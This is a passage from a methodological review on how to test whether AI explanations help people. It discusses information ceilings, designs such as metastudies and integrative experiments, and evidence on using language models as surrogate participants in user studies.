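| Opinions of beers | Four kinds | Between −2 and 0 |

The analysis suggests why the results differed. People were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had a lot of room to improve, and the real heatmaps and similar reviews contained between 26% and 39% of the information they were missing. For opinions, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what people had already worked out by reading the review. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment.

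That claim is too strong, because by their own account an explanation with no new information can still help people use the information they already have. Accuracy can also rise for other reasons. Random heatmaps, which highlighted words by chance, improved it by 7 points, and their interval overlaps that of the real heatmaps. People may have followed the AI more often when its answer came with any highlighting, as they might with an empty explanation. The gain from real heatmaps therefore does not measure how much of their information people used.

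Guo and colleagues argue that their analysis also refutes Fok and Weld's verification theory, since an explanation can be useful without directly revealing the right answer. But Fok and Weld's claim is about people and an AI together doing better than either alone. An explanation that makes people more accurate does not contradict that claim if the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

### Two reasons for finding no effect

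Suppose a study finds that the loan chart makes no difference. In the example above, that would mean the officers missed the 4 points of new information in the chart. But the result could also occur if the chart contained no new information. Suppose that, among the applicants whom officers expected to repay, 12 of the 20 with marked debts and 36 of the 48 others did repay. The officers would still be right 68 times, but an ideal user would never have reason to overrule them based on the chart.

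A user study alone can't distinguish these cases, although they have different implications for other explanations. If the chart gives the officers no new information, a clearer layout cannot add any, and neither can another technique that picks out the same facts. Those facts could still be informative for trainees who know less than the officers, or for a different decision. If the officers missed information that was there, the failure is only weak evidence against the technique, because training or a better display might help them use that information. This seems to have happened with the written maze paths, since the same paths reduced overreliance when the researchers drew them on the maze.

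In the paper's clearest example of unused information, a language model stood in for a human user and had to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed the most important features inside the other model and contained more than half of the useful information that the stand-in lacked. But a list of one feature did not change the stand-in's accuracy, and a list of five raised it by only 4 points.

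### What the calculation requires

The method needs a decision with a right answer that researchers can find out. It therefore suits predicting whether a loan will be repaid better than judging whether a comment is offensive, because people disagree about that. The method also needs a scoring rule, and a different rule can change which explanation is more valuable. The loan example deducted one point for every mistake, but a bank may lose far more from a default than from turning away a good customer.

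Guo and colleagues suggest testing many rules and using the worst case when the right one is uncertain. But the worst case, taken literally, includes rules that penalise one mistake so heavily that nobody should ever risk it. Under such a rule, information is worthless because it can't change the decision. Comparing two explanations under each plausible rule would be more informative.

The hardest requirement to meet is the *joint distribution*, or how often each combination of information and outcome occurs. The table of loan applicants has only eight combinations, but every hotel review is different. If each review appears once in the data, an ideal user could match each one to its label and seem to be right every time. The researchers avoid this by sorting similar reviews into groups and checking the result on reviews they had set aside, so the ceiling depends on how they form the groups.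 For the hotel reviews, their rounded figures imply an ideal user would be right almost every time, which seems optimistic. They also say that a user study should show people the grouped information for the ceiling to apply, which is hard to do with real reviews or X-rays.

Even a perfect ceiling would not predict what people will do. Guo and colleagues warn that the technique with the most information may not help most in practice. A developer could use the calculation to choose which of ten new techniques to test, and could time people checking answers with each one. But predicting the gain in accuracy from those two measurements would require user studies of enough other techniques to show how they relate to the gain.

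## Which experiments could support a conclusion about explanations in general?

To predict how much a new explanation will help, researchers need user studies that cover many techniques and produce comparable results. They have proposed several designs for such studies.

| Design | What researchers do | Claim it can support | What they must assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of tasks and methods | Test many techniques on many real tasks | Which technique suits a task where few people have tried any | Success follows a few patterns that tasks share | A study with real users for every entry |
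| Crossed experiment | Test all combinations of a few techniques, models and presentations | How much each factor matters among those tested | The combinations exist | The number of combinations multiplies |
| Stratified stimuli | Choose a few stimuli that differ in other possible causes | Why an effect occurs | They have thought of the other causes | Careful preparation |
| Metastudy | Randomise many details of one experiment | Whether an effect survives changes to those details | Their list includes the details that matter | Many short trials |
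| Integrative experiment | Sample a wide range of possible experiments and predict new ones | What will happen in untested experiments within that range | They have described the range well | Thousands of participants |

### A table of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each entry records how well people did the task with that method. For example, one entry might be how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30 in the United States.

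Researchers could predict some of the missing entries by *matrix factorisation*, which film services use to recommend films from other viewers' ratings. It gives every task and every method a few hidden numbers, chosen to fit the known entries. The simplest version has one number for each:

predicted gain = task's number × method's number

Suppose feature scores raise people's accuracy by 2 points on loan decisions and counterfactuals raise it by 4. If feature scores raise accuracy by 3 points on hiring decisions, the predicted gain from counterfactuals on hiring is 6 points. Researchers would then try to work out what the hidden numbers stand for. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that tasks may differ in how much time people have, how expert they are, and whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model. Cheaper experiments with simplified tasks could test these guesses.

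The table is less useful for a technique that nobody has tested. A film service can't predict what new viewers will like from ratings alone until they have rated something, and researchers can't estimate the hidden number for a technique with no entries from the table alone. They could predict its results only if they knew what the numbers stood for and could measure that in the new technique.

Filling in the table would also require many professionals, because each entry needs a study in a real application. With ten tasks, ten methods and 50 professionals per entry, the total would be 5,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend shared collections of problems, ideally linked to experts who have agreed to test new methods on them.

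### Choosing stimuli to find the cause

A result is easier to extend to new explanations when researchers know what caused it. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that psychologists have been choosing stimuli for the wrong reason for at least 60 years. Most advice is to choose them for *external validity*, which here means that they should have about the same effect as the stimuli left out. Simonsohn would choose them for *internal validity*, which means that they should have their effect for the reason the researchers propose.

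This changes how many stimuli a study needs. Advice based on external validity calls for dozens or even hundreds, whereas Simonsohn thinks five to ten can often be more than enough if researchers choose them well. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), which he wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, describes a way to choose them called "Mix-and-Match". It is a form of *stratified sampling*, in which researchers divide the possible stimuli into categories and take some from each by a rule that others can repeat.

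For example, a team might think that counterfactuals help people by naming a change that would alter the output. The team could include both short and long counterfactuals, some that mention income and others that mention less familiar facts. If counterfactuals beat feature scores in every category, neither brevity nor familiarity could be the whole reason.

The team would then draw a *stimulus plot*, which shows the result for each stimulus next to the spread that chance would produce if every stimulus had the same true effect. Simonsohn drew one for a study in which people read 20 pairs of stories about a secret misdeed and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal it. On average, people found revealing it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, but the difference was significant for only 11 of the 20 pairs. The largest difference came from the pair about a man who cut himself,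 either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal this secret to get him help rather than to punish him.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In another study, 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs. They chose Black partners about equally often in expansive and constricted poses (22% and 23%), and the original paper concluded that pose made no difference. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the partners. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one.

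Wells and Windschitl had already argued in 1999 that an unusual stimulus can mislead researchers about the cause of their result, so the idea is less new than Simonsohn suggests. It also doesn't replace sampling for every purpose. Ten carefully varied explanations may reveal why counterfactuals help, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how much counterfactuals help on average or how large τ is. A claim that explanations usually help still requires external validity.

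### Randomising what should not matter

Researchers who can't guess which details of an experiment matter can randomise as many as possible. Baribault, Donkin and colleagues call this kind of experiment a *metastudy* in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory* (2018). They used one to test a published finding about subliminal cues, which appear too briefly for people to notice.

Participants moved a mouse pointer to the centre of a target and clicked. A letter shown just beforehand meant they should be either quick or accurate. In some trials, other symbols flashed before and after the letter to hide it. The original researchers had reported that people followed the instruction anyway, but they had used only one set of colours, symbols and timings. Baribault and colleagues drew new ones at random for every block of trials. Six laboratories tested 346 people in 14 blocks each, for a total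 of up to 4,844 tiny experiments.

A single block provides little evidence, so the researchers pooled the blocks in a *hierarchical model*, which is the earlier formula with blocks in place of techniques. It estimates the average effect and the standard deviation of the true effect across blocks. On average, the hidden instruction to be accurate brought people's clicks 3.4 mm closer to the centre, but the standard deviation was 6.5 mm, about twice the average. Baribault and colleagues would call an effect robust if the standard deviation were below about a third or a quarter of the average.

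Colours and symbols made little difference, but some timings made a large one. The effect appeared only where people could correctly identify the "hidden" letter at least 68% of the time, so it depended on the letter being visible. Someone who looked only at the average of 3.4 mm would have concluded that subliminal cues work. One weakness is that the researchers could measure the letter's visibility but not assign it, so visibility also depended on how closely people were paying attention.

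A metastudy of explanations could compare giving people an explanation with giving them none, while randomising the colours, the wording, the order of the features and the cases. If the benefit persisted, researchers could say that it does not depend on those details. To draw conclusions about other techniques, they would need to randomise the technique too. Baribault and colleagues limit their conclusions to the range of settings they used.

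Time limits experiments on explanations more than experiments on mouse clicks. A block of 80 mouse-click trials took about four minutes, or about three seconds per trial. In the alien experiments, one extra concept added about six seconds to an answer, so people could complete far fewer trials in an hour.

### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose sampling from the set of possible experiments, an approach they call *integrative experiment design*. Researchers begin by listing every choice that might affect the result. For a study of AI explanations, the list might include the AI's accuracy, the difficulty of the task, the number of features the explanation shows and its format. Each choice is one dimension of a *design space*, and each possible experiment is a point in it.

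The researchers run experiments at a sample of points, fit a statistical model to the results, and use it to predict the results at other points. Then they run experiments at some of those other points to see how accurate the predictions were.

As the number of design choices grows, there are soon too many possible experiments to run them all. Eight yes-or-no choices allow 256 experiments, and 20 allow more than a million. Researchers can sample experiments at random, or they can use *active learning*, in which they use the statistical model to find the experiments whose results would be most informative.

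Researchers don't need to start with the right list of dimensions. If two experiments match on every listed dimension but their results differ by more than chance can explain, the list is missing something important. If a dimension never affects the results, researchers can drop it.

Almaatouq and colleagues argue that a single integrative study would save money. They estimate that a typical paper costs $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in data collection. An integrative study might cost $2 million and, they say, reveal everything that a programme lasting decades would. At those prices, a hundred ordinary papers would cost about $10 million. But the comparison holds only if the researchers already know which dimensions to vary, and they may have learned that from the hundred papers.

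### A test with 360 versions of one game

The first completed case, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), studied cooperation in a game where each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiply the fund and divide it equally among the players. If four people play and the experimenters double the fund, each coin contributed becomes two, and every player receives half a coin. The group gains one coin, but the contributor loses half a coin. In some versions, players can also pay to reduce another player's earnings. Researchers have disagreed for more than two decades about whether such punishment leaves groups better off.

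The team varied 14 features of the game, including the number of players, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people. The conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish one another. *Science* published the study in April 2026.

In the first wave, the team covered as much of the space as possible. They planned to run each of 320 conditions once, because with a fixed number of participants they could learn more about interactions from many different games than from repeating a few. In the second wave, they ran 40 new, randomly chosen conditions 8 to 12 times each.

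On average, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of players' coins in the second wave. But it cost money, and groups ended up slightly worse off. The researchers scored each group's earnings so that 0 meant nobody had contributed and 1 meant everybody had contributed everything. The average score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which was not quite significant (p = 0.056). In one pair of conditions it fell from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it rose from 0.63 to 0.81.

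These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because the largest and smallest of 20 uncertain estimates are likely to be partly due to chance. Only 37% of the variation between the 20 pairs was more than chance would produce.

The predictions are stronger evidence. The team fitted several statistical models to the first wave, then used them to predict how well groups would do with punishment in the 20 new games. The models' inputs were each game's features and its result without punishment. The team also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same predictions.

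| Forecaster | Share of variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best statistical model | 0.53 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.38 |
| Laypeople, averaged | 0.05 |
| Academics, averaged | 0.02 |

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average result of the earlier games with punishment. The best model's typical error was about 31% smaller than the error from that guess. None of the 553 people did as well, although only six of the academics had published research on these games. The model's advantage is somewhat uncertain because there were only 20 games to predict, and the 95% interval for the difference in error between the model and the academics' average just includes zero.

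The R² of 0.53 also measures how accurately the predictions matched how well groups did with punishment, not how much difference punishment made. Some of that accuracy presumably came from knowing how the same game had turned out without punishment.

The most useful feature for prediction was whether players could chat. The model's error rose by 60% when the researchers shuffled this information, and by 18% when they shuffled the next most useful feature, whether players' coins started in the shared fund or in their own accounts. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat, so a team that varied the length of the game but not communication would have found an effect or missed it depending on whether its players could chat. The cost and severity of punishment, which many earlier researchers had studied, hardly improved the predictions.

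This is evidence that mixed experimental results can follow patterns that researchers can learn and test, but it doesn't show that results about explanations do. Nearly all the game's features were also numbers or yes-or-no choices that everyone defines in the same way, an advantage that explanations lack.

### Better theories or more realistic samples?

The journal that published the proposal by Almaatouq and colleagues also published 31 commentaries on it. Some critics wanted better theories. *The social sciences needs more than integrative experimental designs* (2024) accepts the method but argues that the lack of adequate theories is an equally important problem. It calls for well-specified, grounded theories and argues that better theories and integrative experiments would complement each other.

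Almaatouq and colleagues reply that a theory can come from anywhere, including a machine-learning model, and that researchers should judge it mainly by how well it predicts the results of experiments that were not used to build it. They admit that an accurate theory may be too complicated to give people a feeling of understanding, but they would still choose accuracy. That choice suits someone who needs to predict the effect of an explanation in a known range of tasks. A designer inventing a new technique would benefit more from a hypothesis about why explanations help, such as that they make the AI's answers easier to check, because it may still apply outside the range researchers have sampled.

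Other critics would have researchers first define the situations they want to draw conclusions about, then sample from those situations or imitate them closely. *Representative design*, by Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, defends this idea, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed some 70 years earlier. Holleman and colleagues object that a design space will include combinations that rarely or never occur, and that researchers have no way to tell which ones are representative. They give the example of a study in which researchers tested more than 10,000 pairs of gambles without asking whether people ever face gambles like these.

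Applying their approach to explanations would mean listing the explanations that banks and hospitals use and testing a sample of them with the people who use them. The average from such a sample would estimate the average benefit of explanations now in use. The average over a design space depends on which points the researchers chose, and these may include combinations that nobody has a reason to care about because no one would build them.

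Almaatouq and colleagues agree that researchers who want to generalise to existing situations should sample from those situations, but they point out that situations change. Their example is an online music market that researchers built for an experiment published in 2006, which may resemble everyday life more closely now that people stream music. This argument is especially strong for AI explanations, because a representative sample of those in use in 2020 would have included few written by chatbots.

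A third difficulty, raised by Vaynberg and three other philosophers, is that two experiments may seem to occupy the same position in a design space when their authors mean different things by the same word. For example, some studies of explanations measure "understanding" by forward simulation and others by asking people whether they understand. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that nobody has solved the problem of building the space, but say that ordinary experiments suffer from vague concepts just as much. They welcome a suggestion that researchers with opposing views should agree in advance on the space's dimensions and how to measure them.

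Policymakers still could not apply the results of the punishment experiments directly. Almaatouq makes this point in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) and advises them to run an integrative experiment in the setting they care about. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know about explanations for radiologists would need experiments with radiologists.

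### Four techniques, three models and three presentations

A team with a few hundred participants could still run a crossed experiment, which extends the earlier two-by-two comparison of content and format. Suppose an AI predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and participants guess its predictions. The team tests four explanation techniques (feature scores, rules, counterfactuals and similar cases) on three models (a linear regression, a neural network and a large collection of decision trees). It uses three presentations (a chart, sentences and a table), which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, or *cells*.

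If each person saw only one cell, 200 people per cell would require 7,200 people. Instead, 600 people can each see 12 cells, which still puts 200 people in every cell. Everyone sees each of the 12 pairs of technique and model once, but three groups of 200 see them in different presentations. One group might see the neural network's rules in a chart, another in sentences and the third in a table. This design uses *planned missingness*, which means researchers decide in advance which items each person will skip. According to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, studies may need more than 100 stimuli to detect small effects, but people judging that many may become tired and give less valid answers.

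If each participant makes five guesses per cell, the 60 guesses would take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. The team should draw the loan applications at random from a large pool, so that no result depends on one unusual applicant. For each model, they should also include some applications shown without an explanation. Otherwise they would learn which explanations are better than others, but not whether any of them helps.

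Each person contributes one score per cell, so there are 7,200 scores to analyse:

| Question | Averages to compare | Scores in each average |
|---|---|---|
| Does the technique matter? | 4 | 1,800 |
| Does the model matter? | 3 | 2,400 |
| Does the presentation matter? | 3 | 2,400 |
| Does the best technique depend on the model? | 12 | 600 |
| Does the best technique depend on the presentation? | 12 | 600 |
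| Does the best presentation depend on the model? | 9 | 800 |
| Does the best pairing of technique and presentation depend on the model? | 36 | 200 |

Comparisons between techniques would be precise, because the difference between any two would have a standard error of at most about 0.06, again in standard deviations of the scores. If rules did best with all three models and in all three presentations, the team would have good evidence that the advantage does not come from one chart or one model, which most of the studies described earlier could not show.

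In this design, people may remember what they learned about a model from one explanation when they see the next, which would make the techniques look more alike than they are. Randomising the order spreads this effect evenly over the techniques but doesn't remove it.

### Why four techniques are too few

The same experiment would provide much less evidence about techniques in general. Suppose it finds benefits of 0.4 for rules, 0.1 for feature scores and 0 for similar cases, and a harm of 0.3 for counterfactuals. The standard deviation of these four effects is about 0.3, which is the obvious estimate of τ. But the spread of four effects can easily be smaller or larger than the spread in the population they come from.

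The following intervals show how uncertain the estimate would be even with unlimited participants, assuming that the techniques are a random sample, that their effects follow a normal distribution, and that the standard deviation of the effects among those tested is 0.3.

| Techniques tested | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 to 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.21 to 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.23 to 0.44 |

With four techniques, the true value of τ could be almost four times the estimate. The 95% margin of error for the average benefit would be 0.48, so the observed average of 0.05 would be compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. If the team knew that τ was 0.3, the margin would be only 0.29.

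Testing four techniques is more informative if their effects are similar. If the standard deviation of the effects were only 0.05, the upper end of the interval would be 0.19, and the team could reasonably say that techniques of this sort do not differ much. That conclusion would still depend on the four being a fair sample.

### When a combination is impossible

Some of the 36 cells may not exist. Suppose the team can't find a sensible way to show similar cases in a chart, which removes three cells, one for each model. Suppose also that all four techniques are equally good, and that people guess correctly 60% of the time with charts and 70% with sentences or tables. Similar cases would then average 70% and each of the other techniques 66.7%, only because nobody saw similar cases in a chart, the worst format.

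The team can avoid this mistake by comparing all four techniques in sentences and tables only, which leaves 24 cells. They can still compare the three techniques other than similar cases in every format. They could also use a statistical model to estimate the missing results, but they would have to assume that a chart affects similar cases as it does the other techniques, which no data from the experiment could confirm.

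Some explanation techniques work with only one kind of model. The weights of a linear regression explain only that regression, and only a language model can write a self-explanation. Researchers could compare such a technique with others on the kind of model it works with, but asking how well it works for models in general would make no sense.

### Leaving out a whole technique

The most direct way to test whether results extend to new techniques is to hide one technique's results, predict them from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual results. In the example, the simplest prediction for each technique is the average effect of the other three. For rules, this prediction would be −0.07, but the true effect is 0.4, so the error would be 0.47. The error would also be 0.47 for counterfactuals, and 0.07 for each of the other two techniques. Errors as large as 0.47 would give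 the team reason not to expect a fifth technique to have the average effect.

Hiding single cells is not enough. If the team hid only the one cell for the neural network's rules in a table, it could already see from the other eight cells with rules that rules help by about 0.4. Its prediction might be nearly perfect, but the team would learn nothing about techniques missing from the experiment.

The 20 new games in the punishment study were closer to hidden cells than to hidden techniques. They were new combinations, but Alsobay and colleagues drew them from the same 14 features and ranges as the earlier games. The earlier games included many with chat and many without, so the model did not have to predict the effect of a new way for players to communicate.

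To predict a hidden technique's results better than the average of the other techniques does, researchers have to describe techniques by properties such as length, new information or time saved in checking the AI. A statistical model can't use the name "counterfactual" if its data include no counterfactual explanations. Four techniques are again too few, because hiding one leaves three, and almost any property could seem to explain three results.

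The same 600 people could instead test 24 techniques on the three models, with the presentation chosen at random each time. Each of the 72 combinations of technique and model would then be tested by 100 people. The researchers could fit their statistical model to 18 techniques, publish predictions for the other six, and only then look at those results. They would learn less about each technique and how it interacts with presentation, but they would have six tests of whether they can predict the effect of an untested technique.

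If the six hidden techniques were all saliency maps and the other 18 included more of them, accurate predictions would show only that results carry over from one saliency map technique to another. A harder test would hide every technique of one kind, such as all the counterfactuals.

### What a small study can do

Few teams can test 24 techniques, but a team with one technique and 200 people can still learn something about how far its result extends, for example by varying a single detail that ought not to matter. The order of the steps seemed to matter in the apartment experiments, so a team could assign half of the people in each group, with and without an explanation, to make their own estimate first.

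This does not reduce precision for the main question. With 50 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the explanation's average effect is 0.14, the same as in a comparison of two groups of 100. The standard error of the difference in effect between the two orders is twice as large, 0.28. Such a study could detect a large difference, but a non-significant result would not prove that the order is irrelevant.

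Researchers can also report the result for each case, which requires no extra participants. Suppose an explanation truly raises the share of correct guesses from 60% to 70% on each of 12 loan applications, and 100 people with the explanation and 100 without it judge all 12. The measured effects would typically range from about −1 to 21 percentage points by chance alone, so slight apparent harm on one application would be no cause for concern. If the share of correct guesses fell by 20 points on an application, the researchers should look at what was unusual about that applicant.

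Finally, the researchers can state under which other conditions they expect the result to hold. A team that tested feature scores in a bar chart might expect the same benefit with other loan data but not with image classifiers, and explain why. If the team also publishes the details of its model, cases and screens, others can include the study in a larger design and test that expectation. Almaatouq and colleagues see this as one way small laboratories can contribute, because exploratory studies can identify the variables that a large experiment should include.

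## Can language models stand in for participants so that more techniques are tested?

Testing 24 techniques takes hundreds of people, but a language model can answer the same questions in their place for a tiny fraction of the cost. A language model used this way is called a *surrogate participant*. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to do forward simulation in 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation technique and other settings, for about $7. By comparison, *XAI-Arena* paid 48 people £6.50 each, or £312 in total, to rate six explanations.

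At these prices, surrogates could cover every cell of a crossed experiment or a large part of a design space. How accurate they need to be depends on what researchers use them for. They only have to be better than guesswork to help choose which conditions to test on people. They have to rank explanations correctly to predict which one people will do best with. If they are to replace people, they also have to get the size of each effect right, including for techniques that nobody has tested on people.

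### The first test

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) reran a psychology experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven language models as participants. An app predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants saw either counterfactual explanations or causal ones, which name what led to the prediction. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output for new cases, and said how confident they were.

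The original experiment tested how familiarity, explanation type and the combination of the two affected each of these three measures, giving nine results. The two best models, GPT-4o mini and the largest Qwen 2 model, reproduced six of them. All the models did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence.

Six out of nine is probably a generous estimate of what a researcher could expect, because it is the score of the best two of seven models. The match with people also depended on whether a model could see its earlier answers, and it improved in 11 of 14 cases when the researchers averaged repeated answers before analysing them. Someone with no human results to compare against would not know which model or set-up to choose. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one study of two similar techniques, and that the models may have learned from the study's text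 during training.

### Five studies and fourteen models

In a much larger test, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (*Beyond Proxy Metrics*, 2026) chose one published human study for each of five purposes that explanations can serve, and adapted each study for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the explanations rank in the same order in the model's results as in people's, and −1 if the order is reversed. They estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the model's answers at random 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time (*bootstrapping*).

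| Purpose | What people did in the original study | What the researchers compared | Models with a positive correlation | Models with a 95% interval wholly above zero | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learned to judge blood alcohol levels | Counterfactual, causal or no explanation | 13 of 14 | 11 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Predicted people's incomes | AI advice with similar cases, AI advice with feature scores, or no AI | 14 of 14 | 8 | 0.67 |
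| Engagement | Said how likely they were to see a recommended film | Six conditions, one with no explanation | 14 of 14 | 13 | 0.76 |
| Model improvement | Edited training data to make a medical model more accurate | Three dashboards | 12 of 14 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Said whether they would follow a plan for getting a loan | Cheaper and costlier plans | 14 of 14 | 14 | 0.51 |

The results for model improvement were the least certain. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals used a dashboard about the data, one about the model, or one that combined the two. The combined dashboard improved accuracy most, followed by the one about the data. Each surrogate had five attempts to improve a diabetes model, and the researchers kept the best attempt from each run. Twelve of the 14 language models had a positive correlation with the human ranking, but only five of the intervals were entirely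 above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had reproduced the human rankings for teaching and reliance exactly, but their correlations here were −0.5, so a model that succeeds in one study may not succeed in another.

Kenny and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because the human differences were small and the dashboards overlapped. The surrogates also made mistakes that had little to do with how people use dashboards. Of 420 sampled attempts, 21% contradicted the numbers or rules in the prompt. Of the 40 attempts that set a new best score, 19 beat the previous best by one patient out of 116.

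The recourse result looks like the strongest, since all 14 intervals were above zero, but it doesn't compare the models directly with people. The researchers no longer had the original materials, so they created new plans from a different dataset and checked that the models were less willing to follow more demanding plans, as people had been.

### Only six possible orders

Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, which have six possible orders. One order has a correlation of 1 with the human ranking, two have 0.5, two have −0.5 and one has −1. A surrogate that ordered the conditions at random would correlate positively with the human ranking half the time and match it exactly one time in six.

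The 14 models produced 42 rankings in these three studies. Of these, 39 correlated positively with the participants' ranking and 18 matched it exactly, compared with about 21 and seven expected by chance. The models did better than chance, but they are not 14 independent tests because they learned from much of the same text. A correlation of 0.5 can also be misleading, because it means that two neighbouring conditions are swapped. If those are the top two, a developer would choose the wrong explanation. Only GPT-5 mini got all three orders exactly right, and nobody could have known in advance that it would.

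The intervals also treat the human ranking as exact, accounting only for variation in a model's answers. In the teaching study, people were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after none. With gaps this small, another group of people might have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 answers were usually enough to recover about 93% of the comparisons in a model's own full ranking. Collecting more answers narrows the intervals, but it can't correct a model that consistently differs from people, just as adding participants can't reduce τ.

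### Why inaccurate scores can give the right ranking

A surrogate does not need accurate scores to rank explanations correctly, in the same way that a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Kenny and colleagues express this mathematically. If the surrogate's score for each explanation is the human score plus an error, then for explanations A and B:

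surrogate difference = human difference + (error for A − error for B)

The surrogate is certain to put A and B in the right order if

|error for A − error for B| < |human difference|

Suppose a surrogate scores 20 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 23 points too high with causal ones. The first row below uses the human scores from the teaching study, and the second uses an invented larger difference.

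| Human difference | People, counterfactual | People, causal | Surrogate, counterfactual | Surrogate, causal | Surrogate's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points | 63.6 | 61.4 | 83.6 | 84.4 | Wrong |
| 12.2 points | 73.6 | 61.4 | 93.6 | 84.4 | Right |

The surrogate's errors exceed 20 points, but only the three-point difference between them can change the order of the techniques. That difference is enough to reverse a human difference of 2.2 points but not one of 12.2. If the surrogate had instead scored 23 points too high with counterfactuals and 20 too high with causal explanations, it would have exaggerated the 2.2-point difference to 5.2 and still got the order right. The order is therefore sure to be right when the errors differ by less than the human scores do, but it can also be right when they differ by more.

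The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show when a surrogate's errors will be similar. Researchers can check this only by collecting the human scores they hoped to do without. As indirect evidence, Kenny and colleagues compared 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies and found that more models reproduced the human order when the human difference was larger (correlation 0.54). However, 14 of the 26 pairs came from the film study, and many pairs shared a condition.

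### Large differences are the easy ones

If surrogates are reliable only for large differences, they can't be relied on for small ones, where researchers most need help because studies require many more participants. A study with about 25 people per group, which most teams can afford, has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.8 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a benefit of 0.1, it needs about 1,600 per group. In the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, the average benefit of adding explanations to an AI's advice was 0.07 standard deviations.

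Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, show how a good overall ranking can hide this weakness. They compared surrogates with 50 people who read the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The study varied how certain the AI sounded across questions on five topics, giving 15 rates of reliance. People relied on the AI 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 6% to 15% of the time when it sounded unsure. Reliance differed much less between topics, by 4.6 percentage points on average.

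Two of the surrogates ranked the 15 rates almost as people did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.88, because they also relied on the AI more when it sounded certain. But their estimates of the differences between subjects were off by about 20 points on average. For example, people relied on a confident AI 6.8 points more often for college mathematics than for law, while one of these surrogates relied on it 53 points more often. Even the best surrogate had an average error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for simply assuming that the subject made no difference. Wang and Hu did not test frontier models, which might do better, and they compared subjects and wording rather than explanations.

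Language models may also show effects that people do not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of language models with people in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. This is a serious problem for research on explanations, where null results are common.

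In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4 agreed fairly well with 48 people across 32 average ratings (correlation 0.69). This comparison has the same weakness as a ranking of 15 mixed rates, because the averages covered eight different qualities. Some of the agreement could come from people and the model both rating clarity higher than usefulness, whatever the explanation. Within a single quality, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for transparency to −0.89 for *actionability*, which is how much an explanation helps someone decide what to do next. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, from two techniques, so neither extreme is reliable. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and language models agreed on the rank of only one condition, the baseline.

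### What gets lost in the prompt

Kenny and colleagues turned most of the explanations into text. They wrote feature scores as numbers and described the film explanations in words, and in one case the prompt described a histogram where the original participants had seen a table. The model-improvement study did include an image of the data. Surrogates that read a description of a chart can't show whether people would misread the chart, or whether a crowded screen would distract them from a mistake. In the cancer study by Rago and colleagues, members of the public rated text about a point higher than a chart of the same scores, a difference that would disappear if both were turned into text.

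Kenny and colleagues also changed some of the tasks. They replaced the blood-alcohol problem with an invented formula, because the models had probably learned the real one. The precaution was sensible, but it means that the human and surrogate rankings come from different tasks. If the rankings had disagreed, it would have been unclear whether the participants or the task caused the difference.

A model may also be too good at a task to need an explanation. Kenny and colleagues used a second task to test reliance, guessing people's professions from short biographies, but left it out of their main results because the models did so well without help. Poché and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini, which seemed to ignore the explanations when it could see the real names of the professions, so they replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". More capable models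 will probably make this problem worse, because they will solve more of the tasks that people find hard.

### From familiar techniques to new ones

The five human studies in the benchmark date from between 2000 and 2024, so the models may have learned their results during training. Kenny and colleagues checked this for the film study by asking GPT-4o what ratings people had given to each explanation. Its answers correlated only weakly with the published ratings (0.21). But they tested only one model on one study, and they point out that a model can fail to recall a result that was in its training data. A model could also have learned from many other papers that counterfactuals tend to help people, even if it can't quote any particular result, but no such papers would exist for a new technique.

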